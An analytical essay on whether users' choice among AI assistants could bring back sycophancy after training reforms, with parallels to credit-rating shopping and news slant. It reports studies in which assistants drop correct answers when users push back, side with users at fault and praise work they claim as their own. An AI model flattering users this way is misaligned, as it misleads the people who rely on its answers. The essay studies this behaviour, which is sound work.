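# User choice among AI models as a route for flattery to return after training reforms

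## What is AI flattery, and what would a training reform remove?

Sycophancy, or flattery, is an AI assistant's tendency to agree with, praise or validate a user beyond what the evidence warrants. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. A user asked ChatGPT which country was the largest producer of rice in 2020, and it correctly answered China. The user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", without offering a figure or source. The assistant apologised for the error, cited data from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization that supposedly put India first, and thanked the user for the correction. When asked for a final answer, it said India.

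People ask AI assistants questions they could easily look up, but also ones whose answers are harder to check. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, cite a survey in which nearly half of the respondents under 30 reported having used AI for relationship advice. The usual explanation for flattery is that developers train assistants on human approval. That suggests taking the training reward from somewhere other than the person the assistant advises. Even if this remedy worked as intended, flattery could still return because users choose which assistant to use and developers compete for them, though whether it would is an open question.

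### The forms that flattery takes

The word "sycophant" comes from ancient Athens, where it described people who made false accusations for personal advantage. The modern usage can apply to a language model that has no motive. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, reviewed how researchers measure the behaviour and found five main methods and no agreed definition. Rates from different studies are therefore rarely comparable, and it helps to know which behaviour each study counted. None of the reviewed studies had measured how people perceive the answers.

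In the rice exchange, the assistant gave up a correct answer. Sharma and colleagues sent the same doubting reply to five assistants of that period after they answered questions from five standard test sets, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions. Sometimes an assistant never gives the correct answer, even though it can do so in another context. One assistant could name John Donne as the author of the poem "Song", yet it discussed the poem as Sylvia Plath's when the user attributed it to Plath.

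Endorsing the user's conduct is harder to detect, because there is often no fact to check. Cheng and colleagues call it social sycophancy, and note that an assistant can do it while contradicting the user. Someone who writes "I think I did something wrong" may be told they did nothing wrong, which contradicts them but is what they hoped to hear. To measure this, the researchers took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was at fault, and kept only cases in which readers had ruled against the poster. Eleven models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. The readers' norms are probably American, so the figure measures how often models disagree with that group, which is not quite the same as how often they are morally wrong.

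Assistants also praise the user's work. Sharma and colleagues asked for comments on arguments, poems and solutions to maths problems. The comments were more favourable when the user said they had written the text or really liked it, and harsher when the user said they disliked it, although the text was the same.

A warm tone is different from flattery, since an assistant can be kind and still tell someone that a business plan will fail. But the two may be hard to separate in practice. Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher reported in *Nature* in 2026 that training models to be warm can reduce their accuracy and increase sycophancy.

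Agreement is not a fault in itself, since users are often right. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) describes a study of three chatbots that reported a sycophancy rate of 58%, but that figure includes cases where the chatbot gave way to a user who was right as well as cases where the user was wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem. The team at Meta first labelled whether each user's claim was sound, then counted only inappropriate agreement, meaning answers that fail to challenge a claim that needs correcting.

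### How training on approval rewards agreement

Preference-based training trains a model to produce the answers that people, or a model that imitates them, rate more highly. Its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), works roughly as follows. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such picks to score any answer. The developer then adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. If raters lean towards answers that agree with whatever the prompt asserts, the reward model can learn to score agreement highly in general, and the last step then makes the assistant more likely to agree with users across many topics.

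*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when training increases flattery. In its idealised model, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(β·r), where r is the answer's score and β measures how hard the developer optimises, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose that before this training a model agrees with a mistaken user 20% of the time, and that agreeing answers all score one point higher than correcting ones. With β = 1, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of about 2.7, which raises the rate to about 40%. With β = 2, it reaches about 65%. If correcting answers score higher, training makes flattery less likely. Training also can't increase flattery if the model never produces the agreeing answer to begin with because its factual knowledge rules it out.

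The same researchers took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the assistant's first reply, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. They scored the responses with publicly available reward models, which predict human approval. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. Drawing several responses and keeping the highest-scoring one increased flattery on those prompts and reduced it on the rest.

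The evidence about human raters has become more mixed since 2023. Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset and found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. They also found that the reward model Anthropic had used for Claude 2 scored a persuasive flattering answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the flattering answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the flattering answer scored higher 45% of the time.

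Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked at the same dataset and two others and found a weaker preference for agreeable answers. They subtracted the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the less agreeable answer from the share in which they preferred the more agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes on models' answers, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which sampled annotators in five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three, and the gap was often largest where the user was right and deserved agreement. But when users made unsound moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and slightly negative in Community Alignment. The choice of raters and the instructions they get seem to matter about as much as any general human taste for flattery.

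Some flattery does not come from training on approval. Sharma and colleagues found that the model that became Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, which suggests that the text it first learned from and the example answers it later imitated also contributed. Changing the reward does not remove this flattery unless the new reward penalises it.

### What a user-independent reward changes

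A user-independent reward is a training signal that does not come from the person being advised and does not predict that person's approval. Unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code behaves as it should, are one example. A user who is certain that a faulty function works may be delighted with an assistant that agrees, but the code still fails the tests and the assistant earns no reward. Here, a training reform is any change that replaces users' approval with such rewards.

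The second half of the definition matters because a developer could stop collecting human ratings, hand the grading to another AI model, and still reward flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write grading instructions for attractive values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning flattery. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, under 20 such sets of instructions and under 20 opposites. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% in the first group and 36.9% in the second, and the gap was still growing when training stopped. No user rated any answers, but the graders still favoured what a user would probably like to hear. The researchers had picked those 20 values because they looked likely to cause trouble, and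 randomly chosen values pushed in both directions, so the experiment shows that the problem is possible but gives little evidence of how common it is.

Even if a training reform leaves nothing in the reward that tracks what users want to hear, their approval can still influence how assistants behave, because people choose among finished models. This is market-level selection, the pressure on model behaviour that comes from which models people use, whatever the training reward was. Finance has a precedent in rating shopping, in which bond issuers seek several credit ratings and use the most favourable.

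User choice could produce more flattery than training on approval does. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such training produces more flattery when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because a rater who shares the prompt's misconception will prefer to see it confirmed. Developers can avoid this by having someone else rate the answers, but nobody can do the same in a market, where the person who asked also decides whether to come back. The conjecture is untested, and users weigh many things besides one answer when choosing an assistant, so this is only a reason to investigate user choice as a route for flattery.

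### The four links

For user choice to bring flattery back, four things have to happen:

1. Users prefer an assistant that agrees with them.
2. They act on that preference, by staying with assistants that flatter them or by switching to them.
3. Developers notice and respond.
4. The models change as a result.

Cheng and colleagues similarly argue that flattery draws people back to an assistant, that developers have few incentives to curb it because it drives engagement, and that users' positive feedback can feed into training. Their experiments measured what people thought of the answers and whether they said they would return, and the claims about developers are inferred from those results.

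Any of the four could fail. People might like a little agreement but dislike a lot of it, or want it after a quarrel but not when debugging code. They might prefer a flattering assistant but stay with one that writes better software or that their employer pays for. Developers might see usage rise without knowing that flattery was the cause, or might know and choose not to exploit it. OpenAI, for example, withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because it had made the model too sycophantic. And a developer whose training rewards don't depend on user feedback needs some other way to make the model more agreeable.

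Flattery can also increase without retraining. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question, as an assistant with a memory feature might, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models.

The chain also depends on models differing, since users cannot select for flattery if every assistant flatters equally. Without any profile, the rate of inappropriate agreement among those 14 models ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Training alone is unlikely to remove these differences. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to anticipate how its training will shape a model's alignment, which suggests that developers cannot yet fully predict the result. Good behaviour taught in one setting may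 also fail to carry over to another. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports an experiment in which a model trained on documents about well-behaved AI scored about the same on realistic chat and agent tests as one trained on documents about misbehaving AI.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, however, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten known failures that, like sycophancy, have public benchmarks. The best methods reduced the failures and also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not trained against. If every developer adopted methods like these, users would have less variation to choose from, but a developer that expected to lose users by adopting them would have a reason not to.

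## What happened when bond issuers could choose who rated them?

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Moody's, S&P and Fitch dominate the business. S&P and Fitch grade bonds, which are tradable loans, from AAA for the safest to D for those in default, and Moody's uses a similar scale. Bonds rated BBB- or higher are investment grade, and anything lower is speculative grade, or "junk".

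A high rating saves the borrower money because investors accept a lower interest rate on a bond they think is safe. Many investors must also follow rules based on ratings. Becker and Milbourn (2011) explain in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* that many pension funds and money market funds may hold only investment-grade bonds, and that the capital insurers must set aside depends on the ratings of their investments.

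The borrower, or issuer, also pays for the rating. Agencies used to charge the investors who read their ratings, but they switched to charging issuers in the early 1970s, around the time cheap photocopying made it easy for subscribers to pass ratings on. In 2008 S&P's fee for most corporate bonds was up to 4.25 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of the amount borrowed, with a minimum of $67,500. Investors, who read the ratings for free, generally want them to be accurate, while the issuer wants them to be high. An agency that gives in to issuers too often should eventually lose its reputation, leaving little reason to pay for its ratings. Whether that threat is strong enough to keep agencies honest is an empirical question.

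### Shopping among honest agencies

In rating shopping, a bank that is putting together a bond shows its plans to several agencies, gets a preliminary view from each, and hires the agencies whose views it likes. Investors see only those agencies' ratings. Before 2008, an agency typically earned its fee only if the issuer published its rating. *Empirical Analysis of Credit Ratings Inflation* (Chu, 2013) models this process as an auction in the market for commercial-mortgage bonds. Each agency's "bid" is mainly how much of the deal it would require to absorb losses before the AAA part loses anything. The issuer then chooses which agencies to pay.

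Ratings can be too high even if every agency gives its honest opinion. Agencies use different models, so some will overestimate the quality of a given bond and others will underestimate it. If the issuer publishes only the favourable estimates, published ratings will be too high on average.

The economists Skreta and Veldkamp use this mechanism to explain the timing of the trouble. Issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, so the conflict of interest was old. Skreta and Veldkamp attribute the trouble to assets becoming more complex. Honest agencies will give a simple bond much the same rating, so the issuer gains little by asking several of them. Their ratings of a complex bond will differ more, so the highest may be far too high.

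Investors could correct for this if they knew how many agencies the issuer had approached. Agencies could also publish ratings without being hired. S&P and Moody's rate essentially all taxable corporate bonds sold publicly in the US, whether or not the issuer hires them, so a company can't suppress a bad rating by refusing to pay for it. Unsolicited ratings are much harder to produce for structured products, which are bonds backed by pools of loans or other debts, because agencies can't rate them from public financial data alone. The issuer can block a rating by withholding information about the pool.

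### How catering lowers the standards themselves

In catering, the agency lowers its own standards to win clients who could go to a rival. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models this decision. An agency privately receives an imperfect signal of whether an investment is good or bad, then shows the issuer a proposed rating, which the issuer can buy or decline. Some investors see through inflated ratings, but others trust them. A good rating on a bad investment lets the issuer overcharge the trusting investors, and the agency shares the gain through its fee. The agency is harmed only if the investment defaults and it loses future business as a result.

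In a two-period version of the model, the agency inflates its rating if p × δ is less than one, where p is the probability that a default exposes the inflated rating and δ is how much future profits matter relative to present ones. If the chance of exposure is one in ten, the agency stays honest only if future profits matter more than ten times as much as present ones. During a boom, defaults are rare and trusting investors are plentiful, so the agency is more tempted to inflate its ratings.

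The model also implies that investors can be worse off with two agencies than with one. A second agency gives the issuer another chance at a favourable rating, and the harm from this can outweigh the benefit of the extra information.

Former Moody's managers described this pressure to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, in testimony that Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) quote in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*. Eric Kolchinsky recalled refusing a particularly questionable deal, after which the banker got the two AAA ratings he wanted from another agency. Gary Witt said banks were "more than willing to use the threat of dropping an agency" to get their way.

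### What the ratings before the crisis show

Griffin and colleagues looked for shopping and catering in collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), the products most closely associated with the 2008 crisis. A CDO pools debts and sells claims on the pool in layers, called tranches. The top tranche gets paid first, so it can earn a AAA rating even if the underlying debts are mediocre. The larger the AAA tranche, the more it is worth to the bank selling it. From 1997 to 2007, 84.7% of the AAA capital rated by Moody's or S&P had a rating from both. Of the capital that both agencies rated and at least one rated AAA, 96.3% had a AAA rating from both.

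Deals with two AAA ratings did worse than deals with one, although they should have been safer if agencies were honest and banks merely shopped. The odds that a CDO with one rating would suffer an "event of default", such as missing an interest payment, were 0.28 times the odds for CDOs that both agencies had rated. The ratio was 0.37 after the researchers controlled for how risky investors had thought the deals were. Deals with a single rating made up only about 11% of the sample, so this comparison could partly reflect unusual deals. Investors seem to have believed that two ratings meant a safer deal, since they demanded about 4 to 5 basis points more interest on deals with a single rating. Even at 4 basis points, a second rating on a typical deal was worth around $1.5 million to the issuer, against a fee of about $500,000.

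The better evidence for catering comes from 716 CDOs for which the researchers had detailed data from both agencies. Moody's and S&P disagreed a lot about the underlying debts. For example, their estimates of how likely the debts were to default together differed by 57% on average. Their final ratings still agreed because the agencies departed from their own models. When Moody's model supported a AAA tranche 10% larger than S&P's model did, S&P adjusted its result upwards by about 7%. In the reverse case, Moody's adjusted its result upwards by about 3.5%.

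Larger adjustments to a model's result predicted more severe downgrades later. If agencies had made these adjustments for good reasons, such as information the model left out, the adjusted deals should have performed well. The agency that was initially more pessimistic about a deal also tended to downgrade it further, so its first assessment seems to have been closer to what it believed. These patterns are hard to explain with shopping alone, although banks could only pressure agencies because they were able to shop.

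Becker and Milbourn studied ordinary corporate bonds, where hiding a bad rating is harder. Fitch was a minor competitor to S&P and Moody's in the mid-1990s. Its share of bond ratings in the median industry grew from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but it grew faster in some industries than in others, so the researchers could compare them. S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings in industries where Fitch's share grew more. A typical increase in Fitch's share was associated with a one-step upgrade for roughly one firm in five, or one in nine in a stricter analysis that followed the same firms over time and controlled for their finances.

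Ratings also became worse at predicting default. Firms rated speculative grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms rated investment grade where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high. Becker and Milbourn think the most likely reason is that competition reduced the profits S&P and Moody's could expect from a good reputation, giving them less reason to protect it.

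This result is disputed because Fitch might have grown fastest in industries where ratings were going to rise anyway. Becker and Milbourn tried to rule this out by using only the part of Fitch's growth that its 1995 market shares predicted. But Bae, Kang and Wang, in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015), found no relationship between Fitch's share and the level of ratings after allowing for unobserved differences between industries. The evidence for catering is therefore stronger for CDOs than for corporate bonds.

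Some corporate bond issuers do seem to shop for ratings. In *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?*, Kronlund estimated how generous each agency tends to be towards each firm. New bonds were more likely to carry ratings from the agencies that favoured the firm, especially when a bond had only one rating. Issuers also often delayed less favourable ratings until after they had sold the bond, so even a rating they can't suppress may come too late to affect the price. Bonds with generous ratings were more likely to default later, but investors partly allowed for the bias by demanding higher interest.

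### The reforms left the choice with the issuer

In the summer of 2008, New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached a settlement with the three big agencies under which issuers of structured products would pay upfront for an agency's initial analysis, whatever rating it led to. In Bolton and colleagues' model, this removes the agency's reason to inflate ratings, because the fee no longer depends on the rating. But an issuer could still keep a bad rating private and go to another agency, so Bolton and colleagues argued that agencies should also have to publish every rating an issuer pays for. They warned that an agency paid in advance has less reason to do careful work, and that an issuer who comes back regularly can still reward generous ratings with more business.

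The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tried to encourage second opinions. Its amended Rule 17g-5, which took effect in 2010, requires an issuer of a structured product to give other registered agencies access to the information it gives the agencies it hires. This was meant to let agencies the issuer had not hired publish their own ratings, much as S&P and Moody's do for corporate bonds. Few did, since nobody was paying them for the work.

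The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in July 2010, made it easier for investors to sue the agencies and for the SEC to punish them. It also required the agencies to disclose their methods and track records, and required regulators to stop relying on ratings in their rules. Another provision would have made agencies legally liable as experts for ratings included in a bond's official documents. The agencies refused to let issuers include their ratings, the market for asset-backed securities froze, and the SEC suspended the requirement to include ratings for structured products.

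Congress also considered taking the choice away from issuers. In May 2010 the Senate passed an amendment from Senator Al Franken that would have had a board assign an agency to produce the first rating of each structured product. The final Act kept only an instruction to study the idea. The SEC published its study in December 2012 and held a public discussion the next year, but never adopted an assignment system. Researchers have tested assignment on pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, but issuers of structured bonds in the US still pick their own raters.

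### Did issuer choice undo the reforms?

Evidence from corporate bonds suggests that issuers' freedom to choose did not defeat the rules. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) compared corporate ratings before and after July 2010 and found that they went down. The odds that a bond had a speculative-grade rating were 1.19 times higher after the Act, holding other things constant, and the odds of a false warning (a speculative-grade rating on a bond that did not default within a year) were 1.84 times higher. Investors also reacted less to downgrades, which cut a bond's price by an average of 1.02% before the Act and 0.65% afterwards.

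The researchers argue that an agency could face legal penalties for an optimistic rating on a bond that later defaulted, but was unlikely to be sued for a pessimistic rating on a bond that was repaid. So the agencies protected themselves by rating lower than the evidence justified. This happened most in industries where Fitch had a small share and S&P and Moody's had more future profit to protect. The recession could have produced some of the same pattern, but the results held when they controlled for economic conditions, and ratings became more cautious as the Act became more certain to pass.

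Dimitrov and colleagues warned that their findings may not apply to structured products, where issuers have more freedom to choose. In *Competition and Credit Ratings After the Fall*, Flynn and Ghent (2018) studied new agencies that entered that market after the crisis. The new agencies gave higher ratings than the established ones, whose own ratings seemed to become more generous as the new agencies won business. Flynn and Ghent call the second result suggestive, but it is still notable because they chose a period when the established agencies had terrible reputations and stood to earn little from inflating ratings.

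Around 2013 and 2014, Moody's demanded a larger cushion against losses in the riskiest commercial-mortgage bonds, and banks responded by hiring agencies with easier requirements, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Crisis-Era Lesson on Lofty Ratings Returns in Property Bonds* (2017). S&P lost most of its business in a large part of the same market after a procedural mistake. In *Reputations and Credit Ratings*, Baghai and Becker found that S&P then eased its standards relative to other agencies and won back some of the lost deals as it did so. This pattern fits an agency catering to issuers, but the timing alone doesn't prove that the easier ratings brought the customers back.

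However, the overall distortion seems to have shrunk. Chu and Marc Rysman estimated in 2019 that agencies distorted commercial-mortgage ratings in favour of issuers less after the crisis than before it. Owlett (2016), in *A Re-Examination of Rating Shopping and Catering using Post-Crisis Data on CDOs*, repeated part of Griffin and colleagues' analysis for CDOs from 2009 to 2013. This time, deals with two ratings did better than those with one, which is what shopping among fairly honest agencies would produce. Owlett, writing an undergraduate thesis without access to the agencies' models, couldn't check directly for adjustments. The evidence on government bonds is also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained it. It also found that regulatory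 pressure weakened the temptation to inflate ratings.

My reading of this evidence would be easy to overstate in either direction, so the modest version is worth spelling out.

Every reform left issuers free to choose who rated them, so there was never a ban on choice to undo. Where issuers had the most choice, lenient agencies kept winning business and some stricter ones became more lenient. Legal penalties still had a large effect on the agencies, and in corporate bonds they seem to have outweighed the incentive to give generous ratings.

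Ratings shopping has continued since then. In 2020 Kroll, one of the newer agencies, paid $2 million to settle with the SEC over its failure to follow rating standards for commercial-mortgage bonds and similar products. National Mortgage News' *Ratings shopping never died in CMBS market now facing crisis* reported that a rival, Morningstar, had paid a larger penalty a few months earlier. More recently, the concern has moved to private ratings, which US insurers use for loans that don't trade publicly. A higher rating lowers the capital an insurer must set aside. Staff at the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which US state regulators coordinate, have found that private ratings tended to be higher than their own assessments of the same investments.

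### When choice corrupts a judge

The same thing happens outside finance. In New York State, car owners choose which licensed garage carries out their car's required emissions test. The state limits what garages can charge for the test, so leniency is one of the few ways they can compete. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Some of those customers may have left out of annoyance rather than to look for an easier test, but the garage lost their business either way.

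Choice seems most likely to corrupt a judge when the person choosing wants a particular verdict more than an accurate one, can find out or guess what each judge would decide, and can switch easily. Mistakes must also be slow to come to light, since otherwise lenient judges would soon lose their reputations, and the people who rely on the verdict must fail to allow fully for the bias. Investors in corporate bonds partly allowed for it, but buyers of CDOs paid extra for a second AAA rating that gave them little information.

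When these conditions are missing, competition can improve judgements. Becker and Milbourn mention research that found positive effects of competition among equity analysts, who recommend shares. The institutional investors who use the recommendations pay for them indirectly. Many of the forecasts are also short-term, so errors show up quickly, whereas a corporate bond may not mature until ten or twenty years after its first rating. In an earlier model, Bolton and colleagues also found that competition makes banks less likely to oversell their own products to investors, because each bank wants its products to stand out.

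AI assistants meet some of these conditions. Someone can ask several chatbots the same question in a few minutes, and may never learn whether their advice about a quarrel with a friend was any good. But a major difference is that chatbot users rely on the answers of the assistant they pick, so they are the ones misled. When a bond issuer picks the agency, investors bear the loss if the rating is wrong, and when a car owner picks the garage, other people breathe the exhaust.

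The problem could be smaller with AI models, because users rely on the advice themselves and are often harmed when it is bad. Griffin and colleagues cite research that found ratings were less accurate and less timely when issuers paid for them than when investors did. But someone who pays for a judgement and relies on it may still not want it to be accurate. An insurer that buys a private rating loses money if the loan fails, but benefits from a generous rating in the meantime.

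Some of the remedies for rating shopping are also less useful when the person who chooses the assistant is the one relying on its answer. If issuers had to disclose every rating they sought, investors would learn about the bad ones, but a user who consults three assistants about a quarrel and believes the most sympathetic has already seen the other two answers. Bond investors are sometimes sceptical enough to discount a flattering rating. The user would have to discount the flattering answer themselves, and may instead think the assistant that agrees with them is more accurate.

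## Can user choice favour flattery even if no model is trained to please?

Skreta and Veldkamp's argument about shopping among honest rating agencies also applies to AI assistants. Even if every developer adopts a training reform, some models will still happen to agree with users more than others. If users move towards those models, the answers people receive will be more flattering than those of the average model.

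### A worked example

Let a be the chance that a model endorses a user's claim when the claim is wrong. Even with honest training, a won't be zero, because a model will sometimes make the same mistake as the user. Suppose, for illustration, that a varies among honestly trained models along a bell curve with an average of 30% and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points.

If users chose at random, they would get 30% on average. If they always chose the most agreeable of n models, they would get 30% plus 5 percentage points times the expected largest of n draws from a standard bell curve.

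| Models on offer | Expected largest draw | Average a of the chosen model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 32.8% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 34.2% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 35.8% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 37.7% |

All of the increase comes from choice, because the same honest process produced every model. The effect is modest and grows slowly with the number of models. Going from five models to ten adds only about two points.

Real users don't always pick the most agreeable model, and too much agreement may put them off. A softer version of the example makes each model's usage proportional to exp(βa − ca²/2), where β measures how strongly agreement attracts users and c measures how quickly its appeal fades as agreement increases. This β is unrelated to the one in the earlier formula for training. Usage is highest when a equals β/c, the preferred level of agreement. With β = 10 and c = 20, that level is 50%. Compared with a model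 at 30%, a model at 35% then gets about 19% more use, and a model at 50% gets about 49% more.

If the models' values of a have average μ and spread σ, the average weighted by usage is (μ + βσ²)/(1 + cσ²). With the numbers above, that is (0.30 + 0.025)/1.05, or about 31%, so one round of choice raises the average by only about one percentage point.

But the effect can accumulate. Suppose developers base each new generation of models on the ones people used most, and chance variation in training restores the spread to 5 points each time. Each generation then closes about a twentieth of the remaining gap between the average and 50%. After 14 generations, or seven years if each lasts six months, the average is about 40%, halfway from its starting point to 50%.

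How fast the average moves depends heavily on how much the models differ, and it doesn't move if they are all alike. With a spread of 10 points, the average covers half the gap in about four generations, but with a spread of 2.5 points it takes about 56.

A developer could move much faster than this drift. It could run an A/B test, which gives random groups of users different versions and compares their behaviour, estimate β/c from the results, and immediately release a model that endorses 50% of users' wrong claims. Suppose two developers share the market equally with models at 30%. If one jumps to 50%, its share rises to about 60%. The other can win back its half by doing the same, which leaves both with their original market shares and more flattering models. This resembles catering among rating agencies.

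But choice does no harm if users prefer the honest level. If β were 6 instead of 10, the preferred level would be 30% and the average would not change. If β were 2, users would prefer 10%, and their choices would make assistants less flattering over time.

The example also ignores everything else people care about, such as price and ability. If these are unrelated to how much a model agrees with users, they don't change the direction of the drift. But if the most capable models were also the most honest, users who wanted capable models would get honest ones too.

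### Readers who choose their own news

News is a closer parallel to AI assistants than bond ratings are, because readers choose their own newspapers. Economists disagree about whether competition makes news more accurate, largely because they make different assumptions about why readers reward newspapers that agree with them.

*The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) models newspapers that all receive the same data, such as a new unemployment figure, and can slant their reports by leaving facts out. Readers who only want information dislike slant because it takes effort to see through. If all readers are like this, newspapers don't slant, and competition only lowers their prices.

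Mullainathan and Shleifer then considered readers who also dislike news that contradicts their beliefs. The most profitable report for these readers is a weighted average of the data and what they already believe. The belief gets more weight the more readers care about confirmation relative to avoiding slant. If they care equally about both, the report falls halfway between the data and the belief. This is the same sort of compromise as β/c in the example above.

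If all readers share a belief, a second newspaper lowers the price but doesn't change the slant. The first newspaper was already printing the version readers liked best, so a competitor can't win them over by being more accurate.

If readers disagree with one another, competition increases the slant the average reader sees. A monopolist aims for the middle as long as its readers' beliefs aren't too far apart. Two competing newspapers move away from each other to avoid a price war over the same readers. In the model, they slant towards positions 1.5 times as far from the centre as those of the most extreme readers. This result depends on price competition, so it may not apply to free assistants.

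An assistant can give each user a different answer, whereas a newspaper prints the same edition for everyone. Each user can therefore be treated as a separate market, so the case where all readers share a belief is probably the better guide. In that case, competition between assistants wouldn't remove flattery that users enjoy.

Mullainathan and Shleifer found that a divided press does benefit people who read two newspapers with opposite slants. These readers can put together all the facts, because each newspaper prints what the other leaves out. But if both newspapers lean the same way, reading both is no better than reading the less slanted one. Assistants that flatter a user all lean towards that user's view, so asking three of them about a quarrel may be no better than asking only the least flattering one.

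Readers may also reward agreement even when all they want is the truth. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) gives the example of a newspaper reporting that scientists have achieved cold fusion. A reader who thinks this very unlikely will reasonably conclude that the newspaper is probably unreliable. A newspaper that wants a reputation for accuracy therefore has a reason to print what its readers expect, even if its own evidence suggests otherwise.

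Their model shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose readers are 70% sure of something, and an ordinary newspaper's evidence is right 80% of the time. Readers would expect a newspaper that always knew the truth to confirm their view 70% of the time, but an ordinary newspaper that reported its evidence honestly would confirm it only 62% of the time, so confirming reports look like a sign of quality. If the truth never comes out, the ordinary newspaper prints the answer readers expect in about 21% of the cases where its evidence points the other way.

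This can leave everyone worse off. If excellent newspapers are rare, forcing a newspaper to be honest would increase its earnings and leave readers no worse off.

The distortion shrinks as readers become more likely to learn the truth later, and disappears once that is likely enough. Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore expect little slant in weather forecasts and more in coverage of foreign wars or tax policy. They point out that local sports columnists, whose predictions readers can check within days, don't favour the home team too much. Competition also reduces slant in this model, because a rival may expose a false report. Before the 2000 US presidential election, television news treated Bush and Gore more equally in markets with more competition.

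These results suggest that user choice is less likely to favour flattery when users quickly find out whether an answer was right, which happens more often with code than with advice about a quarrel. Other assistants can't expose bad advice about a quarrel the way a rival newspaper can expose a false report, because they too have heard only one side.

Evidence from real newspapers suggests that they do follow their readers. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant?*, measured the slant of 433 US daily newspapers by comparing their language with that of politicians. In Congress in 2005, Republicans used "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats used "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. A newspaper that mostly wrote "death tax" therefore counted as more Republican.

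Newspapers with more Republican language sold relatively more copies in the more Republican parts of their local market. The politics of potential readers explained about 20% of the variation in slant, while the owner's identity explained only about 4%, which wasn't statistically significant. On average, newspapers' slant was close to the level that would have maximised their profits.

The relationship between newspapers' slant and their readers' politics held when Gentzkow and Shapiro used local churchgoing to predict those politics. Newspapers are unlikely to have much effect on churchgoing, so the relationship probably doesn't arise only because newspapers shape their readers' politics. Still, most of the variation in slant remains unexplained. The measure also compares newspapers with one another and not with the truth, so it shows that newspapers adapt to readers but not how much accuracy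 suffers.

### When competition could make assistants honest

Competition could also help users. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, prove that a user can do almost as well in a market of self-interested AI providers as with a perfectly aligned assistant, even if no single provider shares the user's interests.

The main assumption is that the providers' interests roughly average out to the user's. In the paper's example, a doctor consults AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Each company wants patients to get good treatment, but also wants the doctor to prescribe its own drugs. One company's gain from a prescription is another's loss, so the companies' preferences for their own drugs cancel out across the market, leaving only the shared interest in good treatment.

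More precisely, there must be a fixed set of weights and a fixed constant such that the weighted average of the providers' payoffs, plus the constant, is within ε of the user's payoff for every action the user might take and every state of the world. The weights must be non-negative and sum to one, but nobody needs to know what they are. Geometrically, the user's interests lie within ε of the convex hull of the providers' interests, which is the set of all such weighted averages.

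The version of the theory closest to choosing an assistant works as follows:

1. Each provider commits to how its assistant will respond in conversation.
2. The user looks at all the assistants, works out how well she would do on average with each, and picks the best one.
3. She uses that assistant as well as possible and acts on what she learns.
4. Every provider receives a payoff that depends on what she does, whether or not she chose its assistant.

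Collina and colleagues study equilibria, in which no provider can gain by changing only its own assistant. In any equilibrium, the user's payoff is at most 2ε below what a perfectly aligned assistant would give her. If payoffs run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, she loses at most 0.10.

Suppose the user were losing more than 2ε. Any provider could then switch to the assistant that was best for her, and she would choose it. In equilibrium no provider gains from such a switch, so the weighted average of their payoffs can't rise either. But that average is within ε of her own payoff (plus a constant) both before and after the switch, so her payoff can't rise by more than 2ε, which contradicts the supposition.

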